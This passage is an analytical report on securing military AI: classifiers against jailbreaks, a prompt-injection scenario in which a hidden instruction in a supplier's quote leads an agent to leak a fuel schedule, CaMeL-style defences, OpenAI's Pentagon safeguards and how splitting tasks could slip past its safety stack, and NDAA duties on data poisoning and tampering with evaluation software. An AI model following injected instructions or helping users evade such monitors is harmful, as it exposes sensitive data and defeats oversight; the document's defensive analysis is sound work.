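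Anthropic tested the system on 10,000 computer-generated jailbreaks, which are requests worded to get around a model's refusals. Without the classifiers, 86% succeeded; with them, 4.4% did. The classifiers also raised the share of ordinary requests that the chatbot refused by 0.38 percentage points, and the system needed 23.7% more computing. That much extra computing would be hard to justify for every routine request, such as help with a travel form.

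*Constitutional Classifiers++*, which Anthropic published in January 2026, reduced the computing required by checking in two stages. A small probe first examines the chatbot's internal activity, which takes little extra computing because the chatbot produces that activity anyway. Only suspicious conversations go to a larger classifier. It evaluates the request and the answer together, which helps when neither looks dangerous alone.

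| | 2025 system | 2026 system |
|---|---|---|
| Test | 10,000 generated jailbreaks | 198,000 attempts by human testers over 1,700 hours |
| Result | 4.4% succeeded, against 86% without classifiers | One serious weakness found |
| Harmless requests refused | 0.38 percentage points more than before | 0.05% |
| Extra computing | 23.7% | About 1% |

The security results in the table are not directly comparable, because human testers' attacks differ from generated ones and many of the human attacks were probably poor. The reductions in wrongful refusals and computation are clearer progress. In published tests of other systems, researchers have bypassed several filters used together.

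These figures also have little bearing on the officer's agent, because Anthropic trained its classifiers to recognise a narrow range of dangerous knowledge that doesn't include fuel schedules. A classifier for prompt injection would look for instructions inside documents, and many of those are harmless. A supplier's quote, for example, may tell the reader to send payment to a certain account or return a signed form by Friday. A filter strict enough to catch an enemy's instruction written in the same style would also block honest quotes.

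### Thirty thousand false alarms a day

Even a small error rate produces many false alarms on a system of GenAI.mil's size. If 3 million users each make ten requests a day, and a classifier wrongly flags 0.1% of them, the total is

3,000,000 × 10 × 0.001 = 30,000 false alarms a day

If one request in a million is a real attack and the classifier catches 95% of them, it would correctly flag about 28 of the 30 attacks a day. With the 30,000 false alarms, only about one alarm in 1,050 would be real. Spending two minutes on each alarm would take 1,000 hours a day, or 125 people working eight-hour shifts. The reviewers would see so many harmless requests that they might well dismiss a real attack out of habit.

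A second stage makes the review workload manageable. If a stronger classifier checks every alarm and passes on 90% of the real ones and 2% of the false ones, reviewers receive about 26 real alarms and 600 false ones a day, which three people could read. But the second stage would also drop about three real attacks a day that the first stage had caught.

The portal has so far handled much less traffic than this. CDAO reported tens of millions of requests in the first six months. Even 90 million would average only 500,000 a day, or about 500 daily false alarms at the same error rate. Wider use would raise that number, and so would agents, because one task may involve many checks. If the classifier checks an agent's work 200 times with a 0.1% error rate, the chance that a false alarm interrupts the task at least once is 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 18%.

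If the software automatically blocks any request that raises an alarm, no reviewer has to read it, and a person who makes ten requests a day loses only about one every 100 days. But an attacker whose request is blocked knows that it failed and can change it and try again. A sensible compromise would be to automatically block a request that raises a single alarm and send a reviewer only repeated alarms from one account or document.

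### Limits on tools

The limit on tools should stop the theft of the fuel schedule, because it can work even if every earlier layer has missed the hidden instruction. The programmer Simon Willison has pointed out that an agent can leak data when it combines access to private information, exposure to untrusted text and a way to send information out. The officer's agent has all three. The enemy could not steal the fuel schedule from its folder if the officer removed it first, or if the agent saved its comparison as a draft instead of sending it.

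Both changes apply least privilege to the agent. Rudolf Rojas, a security lead at the US Department of Agriculture, said at the October conference that he would not want to give an agent his own privileges. An officer may need hundreds of folders in a year, but her agent needs only one. Fernandez suggested dividing larger jobs among several agents, each with its own permissions. One agent could read the quotes but not send mail, and another could send the comparison but not open the folder.

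Human review of the agent's work is a poor substitute for runtime controls. Pentagon staff are supposed to check an agent's drafts before submitting them. The officer would find the price comparison correct and approve it, but the agent would already have sent the schedule in a separate message.

Approval before each message would work better, provided that she sees the recipient and the attachment. At ten seconds each, approving 250 messages a year would take her about 42 minutes. The bigger problem is that after 249 harmless messages, she may approve the next without reading it. The software could ask for approval only when a message goes to a new address or includes a file that the task did not call for. At the October conference, Ajay Phogat of Customs and Border Protection wanted a person always involved, while Rojas doubted that agencies had enough staff to involve one at every step.

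### CaMeL: separating the plan from the documents

Google DeepMind's CaMeL builds limits on tools into the structure of an agent. Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) presented it in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*. An ordinary agent reads documents and decides what to do next in the same model, so a document can change its plans. CaMeL gives these jobs to two models and puts ordinary software between them. The supply officer's task would go as follows:

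1. The officer asks for a comparison of the three quotes and tells the agent to email it to her deputy.
2. A "privileged" model sees this request but none of the documents. It writes a short program that opens the three files, extracts a price and delivery date from each, makes a table and sends the table to the deputy.
3. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program line by line.
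4. When the program needs a price, a "quarantined" model reads the quote and returns the price. This model has no tools, so it can't open another file or send anything.
5. The interpreter labels each value with its source and with the people who may see it. If the program combines two values, the result keeps the restrictions of both.
6. Before each use of a tool, the interpreter compares the labels with a security policy. The policy might say that a recipient's address must come from the officer or the department's directory, and that the recipient must have permission to see everything in the message.

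Two protections apply whether or not the system recognises the attack. The quarantined model may read the hidden instruction and try to follow it, but the program has no line that opens the fuel schedule. If the officer's request had involved the schedule, the policy would still block an address that came from a supplier's quote.

The researchers tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking, travel and messaging tasks. In the revised version of their paper, CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks with its security guarantee, and an agent without the defence completed 84%. The first version of CaMeL had completed 67%. CaMeL also used nearly three times as many tokens as an ordinary agent, which would raise costs on a portal with an average of 180,000 agent sessions a week, the figure Breaking Defense reported in April.

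The guarantee covers the agent's actions but not the accuracy of its answers. The tampered quote could still make the quarantined model return a false price, and the deputy would then receive a misleading table in a permitted message. CaMeL also depends on correct policies. If an administrator allows the agent to send any file in the folder to any supplier, CaMeL will permit those transfers. Tasks whose steps depend on a document's contents are also harder. If the officer asks the agent to "do whatever the colonel's email says", the privileged model can't write the full program without knowing what the email says.

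Agents that operate a computer through its screen constantly face this difficulty, because they usually have to look at each page before choosing the next click. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster et al., 2026), a model wrote a complete plan in advance, with branches for what might appear on the screen. The agents kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models on a standard test of computer use. Hostile content could still push an agent into the wrong branch of a permitted plan, so further defences were needed. The method therefore looks much closer to practical use for routine work with files and email than for agents that control a whole desktop.

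GenAI.mil's agents mostly do routine work of that sort. The official who spoke to Breaking Defense named first drafts of after-action reports and staff estimates among the most popular uses. A drafting agent needs to read certain files and write one, so the Pentagon could withhold all other tools by default. Hundreds of thousands of people without security training can't each write a good policy, but the department could offer a few ready-made ones and require approval for anything broader.

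### Logging and the power to stop an agent

A log helps only if it records the agent's actions as well as the conversation. In the supply officer's case, a log of her requests would contain only a normal instruction to compare three quotes. Investigators would also need to know which files the agent opened, which tools it used and where each message went. With those records, software could raise an alarm when an agent assigned to compare prices opens a fuel schedule.

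The records are more useful when people share agents. If 300 officers use the same agent to read quotes, investigators who find a tampered quote can search for every session that opened it and see which ones then sent something out. The Pentagon can count requests and agent sessions on GenAI.mil, so the portal evidently records some activity, but it could produce those counts without recording what each session opened or sent.

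Somebody also has to be able to act on an alarm. Fernandez said the employees responsible for an agent "need to have a kill switch". For a shared agent, that switch should withdraw it from all users at once and work even when its maker is on leave or has moved to another post. A central team could hold a second switch, though the team would need a current list of agents and their owners.

The logs and saved conversations are worth stealing, because a year of requests from every supply office could show where the armed forces are building up stocks. The Air Force warned NIPRGPT's users that information can become more sensitive, and even classified, as it accumulates. GenAI.mil also keeps chat histories, so its records could eventually need more protection than the unclassified network provides. Deleting old conversations would reduce that risk, but it would leave investigators with less evidence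 if they discovered a theft months later.

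## OpenAI's classified-network agreement: safeguards run by the supplier

GenAI.mil handles office work on an unclassified network. A separate agreement, which OpenAI announced on 28 February 2026, puts the company's models on the Pentagon's classified networks, where staff do work such as mission planning and weapons targeting. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three red lines, or uses that the company refuses to support:

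- mass surveillance inside the United States;
- directing autonomous weapons;
- high-stakes automated decisions, such as "social credit" scores for citizens.

OpenAI relies on five layers to enforce them. The models run only in the cloud. OpenAI operates a safety stack around them, a set of safeguards that includes classifiers. Security-cleared OpenAI engineers and safety researchers work with the military. The contract limits what the Pentagon may do with the models, and existing US law limits it further. On 2 March the two sides added wording on domestic surveillance.

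These layers mainly restrain the customer, whereas most military security keeps enemies out. They have to stop misuse by a Pentagon employee who has a genuine account and orders from a superior. The safety stack would also apply to an enemy who stole that account, but a classifier that detects surveillance of Americans is not designed to block a request to summarise war plans. The Pentagon therefore still needs its own access controls and logs.

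### Who could see a breach and who could stop it

OpenAI has published only part of the terms, so several entries in this table are inferences.

| Layer | What it would prevent | Who could see a breach | Who could act | What would disable it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud-only deployment | A model running on a drone | Whoever monitors the data centre | The data centre's operators | A copy of the weights, or a new agreement |
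| Safety stack | Requests that resemble a forbidden use | Cleared staff who may read the alerts | OpenAI, by blocking requests | Splitting a task into harmless-looking parts, or outdated classifiers |
| Cleared OpenAI staff | Misuse in projects they work on | The staff themselves | OpenAI's managers, if the staff may tell them | Loss of clearance or access |
| Contract | Uses outside the agreed terms | Anyone who knows both the terms and the use | OpenAI, by ending the contract | A permissive reading of the terms |
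| Existing law | Illegal surveillance or use of force | Inspectors, congressional committees, courts | The same bodies | Secrecy, or a change in the law |

The Pentagon could weaken several layers with one decision, because it grants the clearances and controls access to the network. If it withdrew the access of OpenAI's staff, the company might have nobody left to read the classifiers' alerts or install updates. This would be a common-cause failure triggered by the organisation the safeguards are meant to restrain.

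Splitting a task is the easiest way for a user to get past the safety stack. Suppose an office buys phone-location records and asks the model to summarise one person's movements at a time. Each request could come from an ordinary investigation. Twenty analysts who each made 500 such requests a day would cover 3.65 million people in a year. To detect this as mass surveillance, the stack would have to count requests across accounts and identify the people as Americans.

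OpenAI says it could terminate the contract if the government broke it. That would stop the misuse, but it would also take the model away from every unit using it properly. In wartime, the company would be under great pressure to tolerate a doubtful use instead.

### The "all lawful purposes" clause

The contract language that OpenAI published begins, "The Department of War may use the AI System for all lawful purposes". The exceptions that follow are narrower than the red lines.

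OpenAI's red line on weapons has no conditions, but the contract forbids the Pentagon to let the model "independently direct" autonomous weapons only where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The contract also cites the rule in Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's 2023 policy on autonomy in weapons, that such systems need rigorous testing before deployment. That rule implies that the Pentagon may field autonomous weapons. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described the principle more loosely on the night of the deal. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic's* (2026) quotes him as requiring "human responsibility for the use of force, including for autonomous weapon systems".

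The ban on high-stakes decisions similarly applies only to those for which existing rules require a person's approval. Software that automatically suspended people's security clearances would cross OpenAI's red line, but it might not breach the contract if no rule required an official to approve each suspension.

The original surveillance clause barred "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, as defined by existing law. The March amendment is stronger because it prohibits deliberate tracking of Americans, including with personal data the government buys. The office with the phone-location records would therefore be in breach. But the ban covers only intentional surveillance, so a system that monitored foreigners and incidentally collected Americans' messages might not violate it.

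The Pentagon also affirmed in March that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would not use the service without a new agreement. Poulson reported in *OpenAI contract with U.S. Cyber Command went unnoticed* that OpenAI had an active $3.5 million contract with Cyber Command at the time. Cyber Command is not an intelligence agency, so the Pentagon's statement doesn't cover it, although one officer has led both it and the NSA.

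Built In's *Is OpenAI's Pentagon Deal as Safe as it Sounds?* explains that OpenAI's contract permits any form of surveillance or weapon that is within existing law and Pentagon policy. The explicit bans that Anthropic wanted would have applied even if the government argued that the use was legal.

OpenAI replies that the contract refers to the relevant laws and policies "as they exist today", so a later change would not loosen its terms. The published wording supports this most clearly for Directive 3000.09, which it cites with a date. Phrases such as "applicable law" and "Department policy" have no date, so a lawyer could read them as the rules in force when the Pentagon uses the model. Unpublished parts of the contract may settle which reading is correct.

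### Weapons that a cloud model could still direct

OpenAI argues that fully autonomous weapons would need edge deployment, which the agreement excludes. Altman had used the same idea during the negotiations. *Sam Altman says OpenAI shares Anthropic's red lines*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes his plan to exclude uses "unlawful or unsuited to cloud deployments", such as autonomous offensive weapons.

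The argument holds for a drone that has lost its radio link, but not for one that is still connected. Suppose a connected drone sends a picture to the cloud, where the model picks a target, and the drone receives the answer 2.5 seconds later. At 100 km/h, it flies about 70 metres in that time. The delay would rule out shooting down a missile but would hardly matter in an attack on a parked truck.

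A weapon can also use the model's output without being connected to the model in flight. A cloud model could analyse a day's reconnaissance images and produce a list of 200 targets, which technicians load onto drones before take-off. An officer with one hour to approve the list would have 18 seconds for each target. It would be debatable whether the model had "independently" directed the weapons.

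A less obvious route is through training data. The Pentagon could ask a cloud model to label thousands of hours of drone footage, then use the labels to train a small vehicle-finding model to run on a drone. The only requests reaching a classifier would be to draw boxes around trucks. The drone would then choose targets using what its own model had learned from OpenAI's, even though no OpenAI model had left the data centre.

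Armed forces already use language models for targeting. According to The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026), the Wall Street Journal reported in March that US Central Command had used Anthropic's technology in the bombing of Iran, including for "target identification". Target identification is part of the process that autonomous weapons would automate, though it is not itself an autonomous attack.

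The principles OpenAI published in July leave room for such work because they do not require a human decision on every action. They require people to make informed decisions about the conditions of use, including the type of target and limits on time and area, and they call for closer scrutiny of systems that automate much of targeting. These requirements are sensible, but a weapon that chose its own targets within an approved area might meet them. The February red line, read literally, would forbid OpenAI's model from directing such a weapon.

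Cloud-only deployment therefore rules out running the model on board a weapon. Preventing the other uses depends on the safety stack, the staff and the contract.

### What OpenAI's staff may see and report

OpenAI also says its deployment lets it "independently verify" that nobody crosses the red lines, partly because it runs and updates the classifiers. On its own commercial service, a company can read the flagged conversations and suspend the account. On a classified network, four things have to go right:

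1. A classifier flags the request.
2. Someone with the right clearance and a need to know reads the alert.
3. That person is allowed to tell a manager at OpenAI who has the authority to act.
4. The manager blocks the use or challenges the Pentagon.

Unlike a set of layers, a chain of steps fails if any one step fails. If each of the four steps works 80% of the time, independently of the others, OpenAI acts on only 0.8⁴ ≈ 41% of breaches.

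The classifier can assess only what passes through it. A request to rank 40 vehicles by how likely they are to carry missiles might come from an analyst writing a report, a training exercise or the software of an autonomous weapon. To tell these apart, OpenAI would need to know how the answer was used, and that information is probably on another system.

Secrecy is the main obstacle at the third step. An engineer who described a secret operation to a manager without clearance could be committing a crime. OpenAI could get clearances for some managers, and the Pentagon could agree to release totals, such as the number of requests the stack blocked each month. OpenAI's announcement describes neither arrangement. An engineer could still report a suspected violation to the Pentagon's inspector general, but then the government would verify it instead of OpenAI.

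The missing details may be in the contract. The Intercept sued for the Pentagon's agreements with four AI companies and obtained more than 400 pages. An amendment dated 27 February has a section on "System Oversight", but the government blacked out all of it. The papers for Google and xAI contain no such section, but this is weak evidence about their safeguards because the government had not yet released their classified-network agreements.

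The same amendment allows OpenAI's engineers to work in combatant commands, the headquarters that direct US forces in each region, to help the military install and use the system. They can see more there than they could from the company's offices, but they are also expected to report on colleagues whose projects they are supposed to help succeed. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer who is now chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research organisation, told The Intercept that companies have a conflict of interest when they report on the risks of their own products. She wants independent assessments instead.

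Anthropic's experience suggests that a supplier may know little about how the military uses its models. When Bloomberg News asked chief executive Dario Amodei whether the military had used the company's tools in an airstrike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren, he said he did not know. OpenAI may see more, because Anthropic's model reached classified networks through other companies.

By July, OpenAI was making a more modest claim. In its principles, it accepts that in highly sensitive settings "our visibility may appropriately be limited", and calls itself "not the right institution to oversee government use of AI". It says government officials should oversee high-risk uses, with audit logs and misuse classifiers as additional tools. This arrangement is more realistic for a classified network, but it does not provide independent verification by the supplier.

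### Why Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms

Amodei (2026) pointed out in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that Anthropic was the first leading AI company on the government's classified networks. Fox News reported in *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict* that the Pentagon asked in January for "unrestricted use" of Anthropic's technology for all lawful purposes. Anthropic wanted exceptions for mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons.

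A summary of Amodei's statement by the website Plushcap gives two reasons: concern for democratic values and doubts about the reliability of current AI systems. The second is an engineering argument. A supplier may know better than its customer how often a model makes mistakes, and a mistake is more dangerous when no person checks the model's answer before a weapon fires.

The Pentagon threatened to remove Anthropic from its systems, label it a supply chain risk, and force it to drop the safeguards by using the Defense Production Act, which gives the government powers over private industry. Amodei objected that the last two threats contradict each other, because one treats the company as a danger and the other treats its model as essential. "We cannot in good conscience accede to their request," he wrote, as quoted in The Free Press Journal's *We Cannot In Good Conscience Accede To Their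 Request*.

OpenAI claimed that its agreement had more guardrails than any earlier one for classified work, including Anthropic's. It said other laboratories had relied mainly on usage policies, while its own technical layers made the same red lines easier to enforce. That is a fair point, because a written policy can't block a request. But technical layers can only enforce a rule once it has been set, and Anthropic's dispute was about the rule itself. OpenAI also told the government that it opposed the supply-chain label, and asked it to offer every laboratory the same terms.

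### The Pentagon's case against supplier restrictions

Military officials argued that they should be free to use commercial AI in any way US law allows, and that further rules from companies were unnecessary, according to The Decoder's *Pentagon pushes AI companies to deploy unrestricted models on classified military networks*. Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons without human involvement.

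If the Pentagon doesn't want those uses, an explicit ban would barely constrain it. It has a better argument about who should decide doubtful cases. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with the administration, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) that commanders can't be certain a critical system will work if its supplier reserves control over lawful military uses. A classifier's mistakes are more serious in military use than in a classroom, because wrongly blocking a warning about an incoming attack could get people killed. An elected government is also more accountable to voters for decisions about war than a company is.

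The Pentagon expects suppliers to restrain other users. In June its technology chief, Emil Michael, said AI companies had a responsibility to be careful about their models' "weaponization potential" (Stassis, 2026, *AI companies have a responsibility to safeguard models against exploitation*). He was concerned about models with powerful hacking abilities.

Biddle (2026), in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, published a contract clause asking OpenAI for a model with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI says this was a Pentagon draft that it rejected, and that the final contract has no such language. The evidence on this is mixed. Biddle had requested only final contracts, and none of the papers were marked as drafts. A government lawyer confirmed that the document was the signed version, but hours later told him to disregard the confirmation. On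 either account, the Pentagon asked for the clause. A model that rarely refused would make the safeguards depend more on the classifiers.

### Two designations and two courts

The Pentagon carried out its threat and designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws. The August ruling in Anthropic's favour concerned only one of them.

That law defines a supply chain risk as the danger that an adversary will sabotage or subvert a system. Judge Rita Lin set aside Anthropic's designation as such a risk, calling the government's record "slim" in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). She found that officials had wanted to make a public example of Anthropic and had no articulable reason to expect sabotage, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain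 risk* (2026).

The other law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld that designation by two votes to one. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* reports that the court reasoned that Anthropic had manipulated Claude by training it not to perform certain tasks, and that its motive made no difference. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon reasonably feared the company might stop Claude from doing work the department considered "contractually authorized and necessary", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

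Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. ABC News reported her view that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". Her reading better fits the usual purpose of supply-chain security. A hidden backdoor is dangerous because the buyer doesn't know about it, but a buyer who knows of a restriction can plan around it or choose another product.

The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could alter the military version of Claude after delivery. But the court considered it enough that the company had trained the model and could in theory supply updates, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). OpenAI has more control than that over its deployment, since it claims full discretion over a safety stack that it can update while the military is using the model. The control that makes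 the stack a strong layer against misuse could therefore also be grounds for calling OpenAI a supply chain risk.

OpenAI's position is safer than Anthropic's in one respect, because the Pentagon agreed to the arrangement. But if OpenAI blocked a use that the Pentagon considered lawful, it would face much the same dispute as Anthropic. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* warns that the ruling could reach other American suppliers whose restrictions conflict with the government's operational needs. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* quotes seventeen former national security officials, who told the court in October that a company can't promise to develop AI safely "if any safeguard DOD dislikes invites a supply-chain risk designation". They added that the Pentagon was still interested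 in Anthropic's Claude Mythos model for its cybersecurity abilities.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Morse thinks the full court will probably take the case, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). Unless it takes the case, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' defence work. Other federal agencies can still use Claude under this ruling.

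### Other suppliers and later changes

The Pentagon soon had alternatives to both companies. It reached classified-network agreements with Google and xAI, and on 1 May it announced deals with Nvidia, Google, SpaceX and others, according to *Pentagon Reaches AI Deals For Classified Network Use* (Setty, 2026). Punto Informatico's *Il Pentagono vuole un modello più permissivo da OpenAI* also lists Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Reflection.

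It is unclear whether any of the other suppliers accepted OpenAI's terms. If one of them has weaker safeguards, a user may be able to switch to its model when OpenAI's stack blocks a request, as users can switch models on GenAI.mil. OpenAI's layers would then keep its technology out of a surveillance project but would not stop the project.

OpenAI says its July principles are consistent with the February restrictions and apply to its existing work with the Pentagon. Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) still listed all three red lines on 26 November. But OpenAI can revise its principles by itself, and OpenAI and the Pentagon can amend their contract without a public vote, as they did within days of the announcement. OpenAI supports legislation on domestic surveillance, autonomous weapons and other high-risk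 military uses of AI in *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026). A law would bind every supplier and the Pentagon, and only Congress could change it.

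## The 2026 defence act: security duties for AI suppliers

The National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) sets American defence policy each year. The version for fiscal year 2026 became law on 18 December 2025, before OpenAI signed its agreement, and has two sections on protecting AI systems from attack. Section 1512 orders the Pentagon to write a security policy for the AI it uses. Section 1513 orders it to write security requirements for its AI suppliers and make them binding. Neither section deals with the uses of AI that OpenAI and Anthropic wanted to rule out.

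### What Congress ordered

The Pentagon had 180 days, until 16 June 2026, to develop and implement the department-wide policy. U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025) lists seven threats that the policy must address:

- model serialisation attacks, in which a saved model file contains code that runs when someone loads it;
- model tampering;
- data leakage;
- prompt injection;
- model extraction;
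- jailbreaks;
- supply chain attacks.

The policy must also set training requirements for staff and standards for testing, auditing and monitoring. Separately, the Pentagon had to review how well its existing practices worked and report to the armed services committees by 31 August 2026. The report had to identify gaps, assess commercial tools for protecting AI in use, and cover unauthorised software, such as a chatbot an officer uses for work.

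U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) requires a framework of cyber and physical security standards for suppliers. The framework must address insider threats, counterfeit parts, data poisoning, tampering, and the theft or accidental exposure of systems and data. It must also include continuous monitoring and incident reporting. Protection must be proportional to the harm that theft or tampering could do to national security or foreign policy, a principle similar to the one behind the Army's tiers.

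The strictest requirements must provide protection similar to that for "national security systems", the legal category for government systems used in intelligence, military command and weapons. Congress told the Pentagon to prioritise the "most highly capable" AI that hackers are likely to want. This fits a large language model better than a small vehicle-finding model, but the Pentagon could still give the small model strong protection under the proportionality rule.

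Neither section names evasion. The phrase "adversarial tampering with artificial intelligence systems" might cover it, but an enemy who paints a truck to fool a system does not tamper with the system itself. Both lists are minimums, so the Pentagon can add evasion.

### Which firms the law covers

Section 1513 applies to any firm that develops, deploys, stores or hosts AI under a contract or other agreement with the Pentagon. It does not exempt small firms. It would cover the company that trains the vehicle model and a cloud company that stores the weights. OpenAI also appears to fit the definition because of its classified-network agreement.

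The law covers systems the Pentagon acquires and their components, including source code, weights, training data, details of training methods, and the software used to evaluate the systems. Its mention of weights fills a gap left by the Pentagon's 2026 software instruction, whose definition of software doesn't include them by name. The law requires suppliers to protect these components but not to provide a list of them, so it doesn't restore the AI bill of materials that the Army dropped.

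Two kinds of firm may fall outside the definition because they have no direct agreement with the Pentagon. The first is a company that publishes a free model, even if a contractor later trains that model on drone footage. A backdoor in the free model would then come from a firm with no duties under section 1513. The second is a subcontractor that labels footage for the main contractor.

*AI Supply Chain and Security*, by the law firm Freshfields, predicts that the rules will still reach deep into the supply chain, to subcontractors of any size. The Pentagon could do this with a clause that makes each contractor impose the same duties on its own suppliers. That would be sensible, because an intruder at the labelling firm could poison the footage without breaking into the main contractor.

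### Data, weights, runtime and pipeline

The two sections list their duties in no particular order. The table sorts them by what they would protect.

| What needs protection | Pentagon's own policy (section 1512) | Supplier framework (section 1513) |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Data leakage, supply chain attacks | Data poisoning, theft or exposure of data |
| Weights | Tampering, extraction | Tampering, theft |
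| Runtime | Prompt injection, jailbreaks, monitoring | Continuous monitoring, incident reporting |
| Pipeline | Serialisation and supply chain attacks, security throughout a system's life | Counterfeit parts, insiders, protection of evaluation software |

Protecting the evaluation software is a useful addition. An intruder who can't alter the vehicle model might alter the program that scores it, so that a bad model passes its tests.

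Prompt injection and jailbreaks appear by name only in the Pentagon's own policy, but Google, OpenAI and xAI train the models on GenAI.mil to resist them. If the supplier framework also omitted these attacks, the Pentagon would need separate contract terms to make the suppliers act on its policy.

### The certification scheme

Section 1513 requires the Pentagon to amend its procurement rules, or "take other similar action", so that suppliers must follow the framework. As far as possible, the framework must extend existing schemes such as the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC). Under CMMC, companies that handle certain sensitive but unclassified defence information must show that they protect it. At Level 2, the middle level, they must meet 110 security requirements from a NIST publication.

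Those requirements mainly aim to keep information secret. They would help stop a thief from copying drone footage, but not a supplier from delivering poisoned footage. An extension for AI would therefore have to add checks on where data came from and who altered it.

The second phase of CMMC, due on 10 November 2026, would have made assessments by outside inspectors mandatory much more widely. The Pentagon suspended it on 13 July and began a review meant to reduce the burden on companies while preserving security, according to Washington Examiner's *The Pentagon is cutting red tape*. The 110 requirements remain in force, and companies must still assess themselves and submit a score, as Elevate's *AI Framework for CMMC* explains. If the Pentagon attached AI requirements to CMMC in its present form, many suppliers would assess their own compliance with them.

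A company that reports a false score risks liability under the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover up to three times its losses, plus penalties, from a company that knowingly makes a false claim for payment. Freshfields describes a steady series of settlements in 2025 with companies that had accepted cybersecurity terms without investing enough to understand and meet them. This risk gives companies a reason to report honestly, but it doesn't correct the score of a company that sincerely believes its weak protections are adequate.

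### What the Pentagon has issued

By the end of November 2026, the Pentagon did not appear to have published the policy, the August report or a draft procurement rule. The first status report on the supplier framework was also due on 16 June. The Washington Examiner's *Binders won't stop bullets* noted that the date had passed, but there appears to be no public account of what the Pentagon told Congress.

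Congress didn't require the Pentagon to publish the policy or the reports, so the lack of public news about them is only weak evidence that they are unfinished. The Pentagon does normally have to publish significant changes to its procurement rules for public comment, and since it hasn't done so, the new procurement rule probably hasn't reached that stage. Meanwhile, the Pentagon's 2025 tailoring guide remains available but isn't binding.

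Congress set no deadline for the framework or the rule, as the law firm Crowell & Moring pointed out in *CMMC for AI?* (2026). The firm also recalled how slowly CMMC had developed. That scheme began with the defence act for fiscal year 2020 and reached its final form nearly six years later, in autumn 2025. An AI framework that took as long would arrive in late 2031, and the vehicle model that a contractor trains today might well have left service by then.

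Some advice to contractors lists requirements that aren't in the law. Elevate, a consultancy that sells compliance services, includes an inventory of AI systems among the framework's "core requirements". An inventory is a good idea, but section 1513 doesn't mention one, and Elevate acknowledges that the framework is unfinished.

### The case for certification and the case against

Certification works best for protections that an inspector can check. In an afternoon, an inspector with a test account could have found the open access and missing logs on the Army's battlefield command platform. If suppliers had to fix such problems before winning a contract, the Army wouldn't have to rely on finding them afterwards.

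Apollo Research's *Seven Provisions in the National Defense Authorization Act* (2025) makes a further argument for the two sections. Apollo, which tests advanced models for deceptive behaviour, warned that an insider or outsider could poison training data so that the model stopped doing what commanders intended. It thought the new standards could help the Pentagon prepare for this. The standards could help if they required suppliers to restrict who can change the data, but inspecting records and access rules wouldn't reveal a backdoor already in the model.

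Section 1533 of the act requires a standard way of assessing the Pentagon's AI models by June 2027 and assessments of all major systems by January 2028, according to *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026). A system counts as major only if it has at least 500 users a year. A targeting model used by 40 specialists would not qualify, although a backdoor in it could do far more harm than one in a popular office chatbot.

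Cost is the main objection to certification. Suppose meeting the AI requirements costs any firm $150,000 a year. A labelling company with annual revenue of $1.5 million would spend 10% of its revenue, while a contractor with revenue of $1.5 billion would spend 0.01%. Some small firms would stop bidding for defence work. The Pentagon would lose their ideas and depend on fewer suppliers, so a flaw at one of them would affect more systems. Freshfields sees an advantage for firms that prepare early, since good security helps win contracts, but preparing early is easier for a firm that can afford to wait for the rules.

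Section 1513 directs the Pentagon to tailor the requirements to each firm's task where practicable. This is better than exempting small firms, which would leave the labelling company as the easiest place to attack. The company could have to prove that it controls access to the footage and records every changed label, without paying for the protections of a data centre that stores model weights.

Compliance that exists only on paper is harder to guard against. A company can write a policy for reviewing logs, show it to an inspector and never read the logs. The Pentagon could reduce this problem by testing whether security measures work. For example, it could change ten labels during an assessment and see whether the company notices. Congress asked for measures of the framework's effectiveness, and the share of such changes that companies detect would be more informative than the number of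 certificates.

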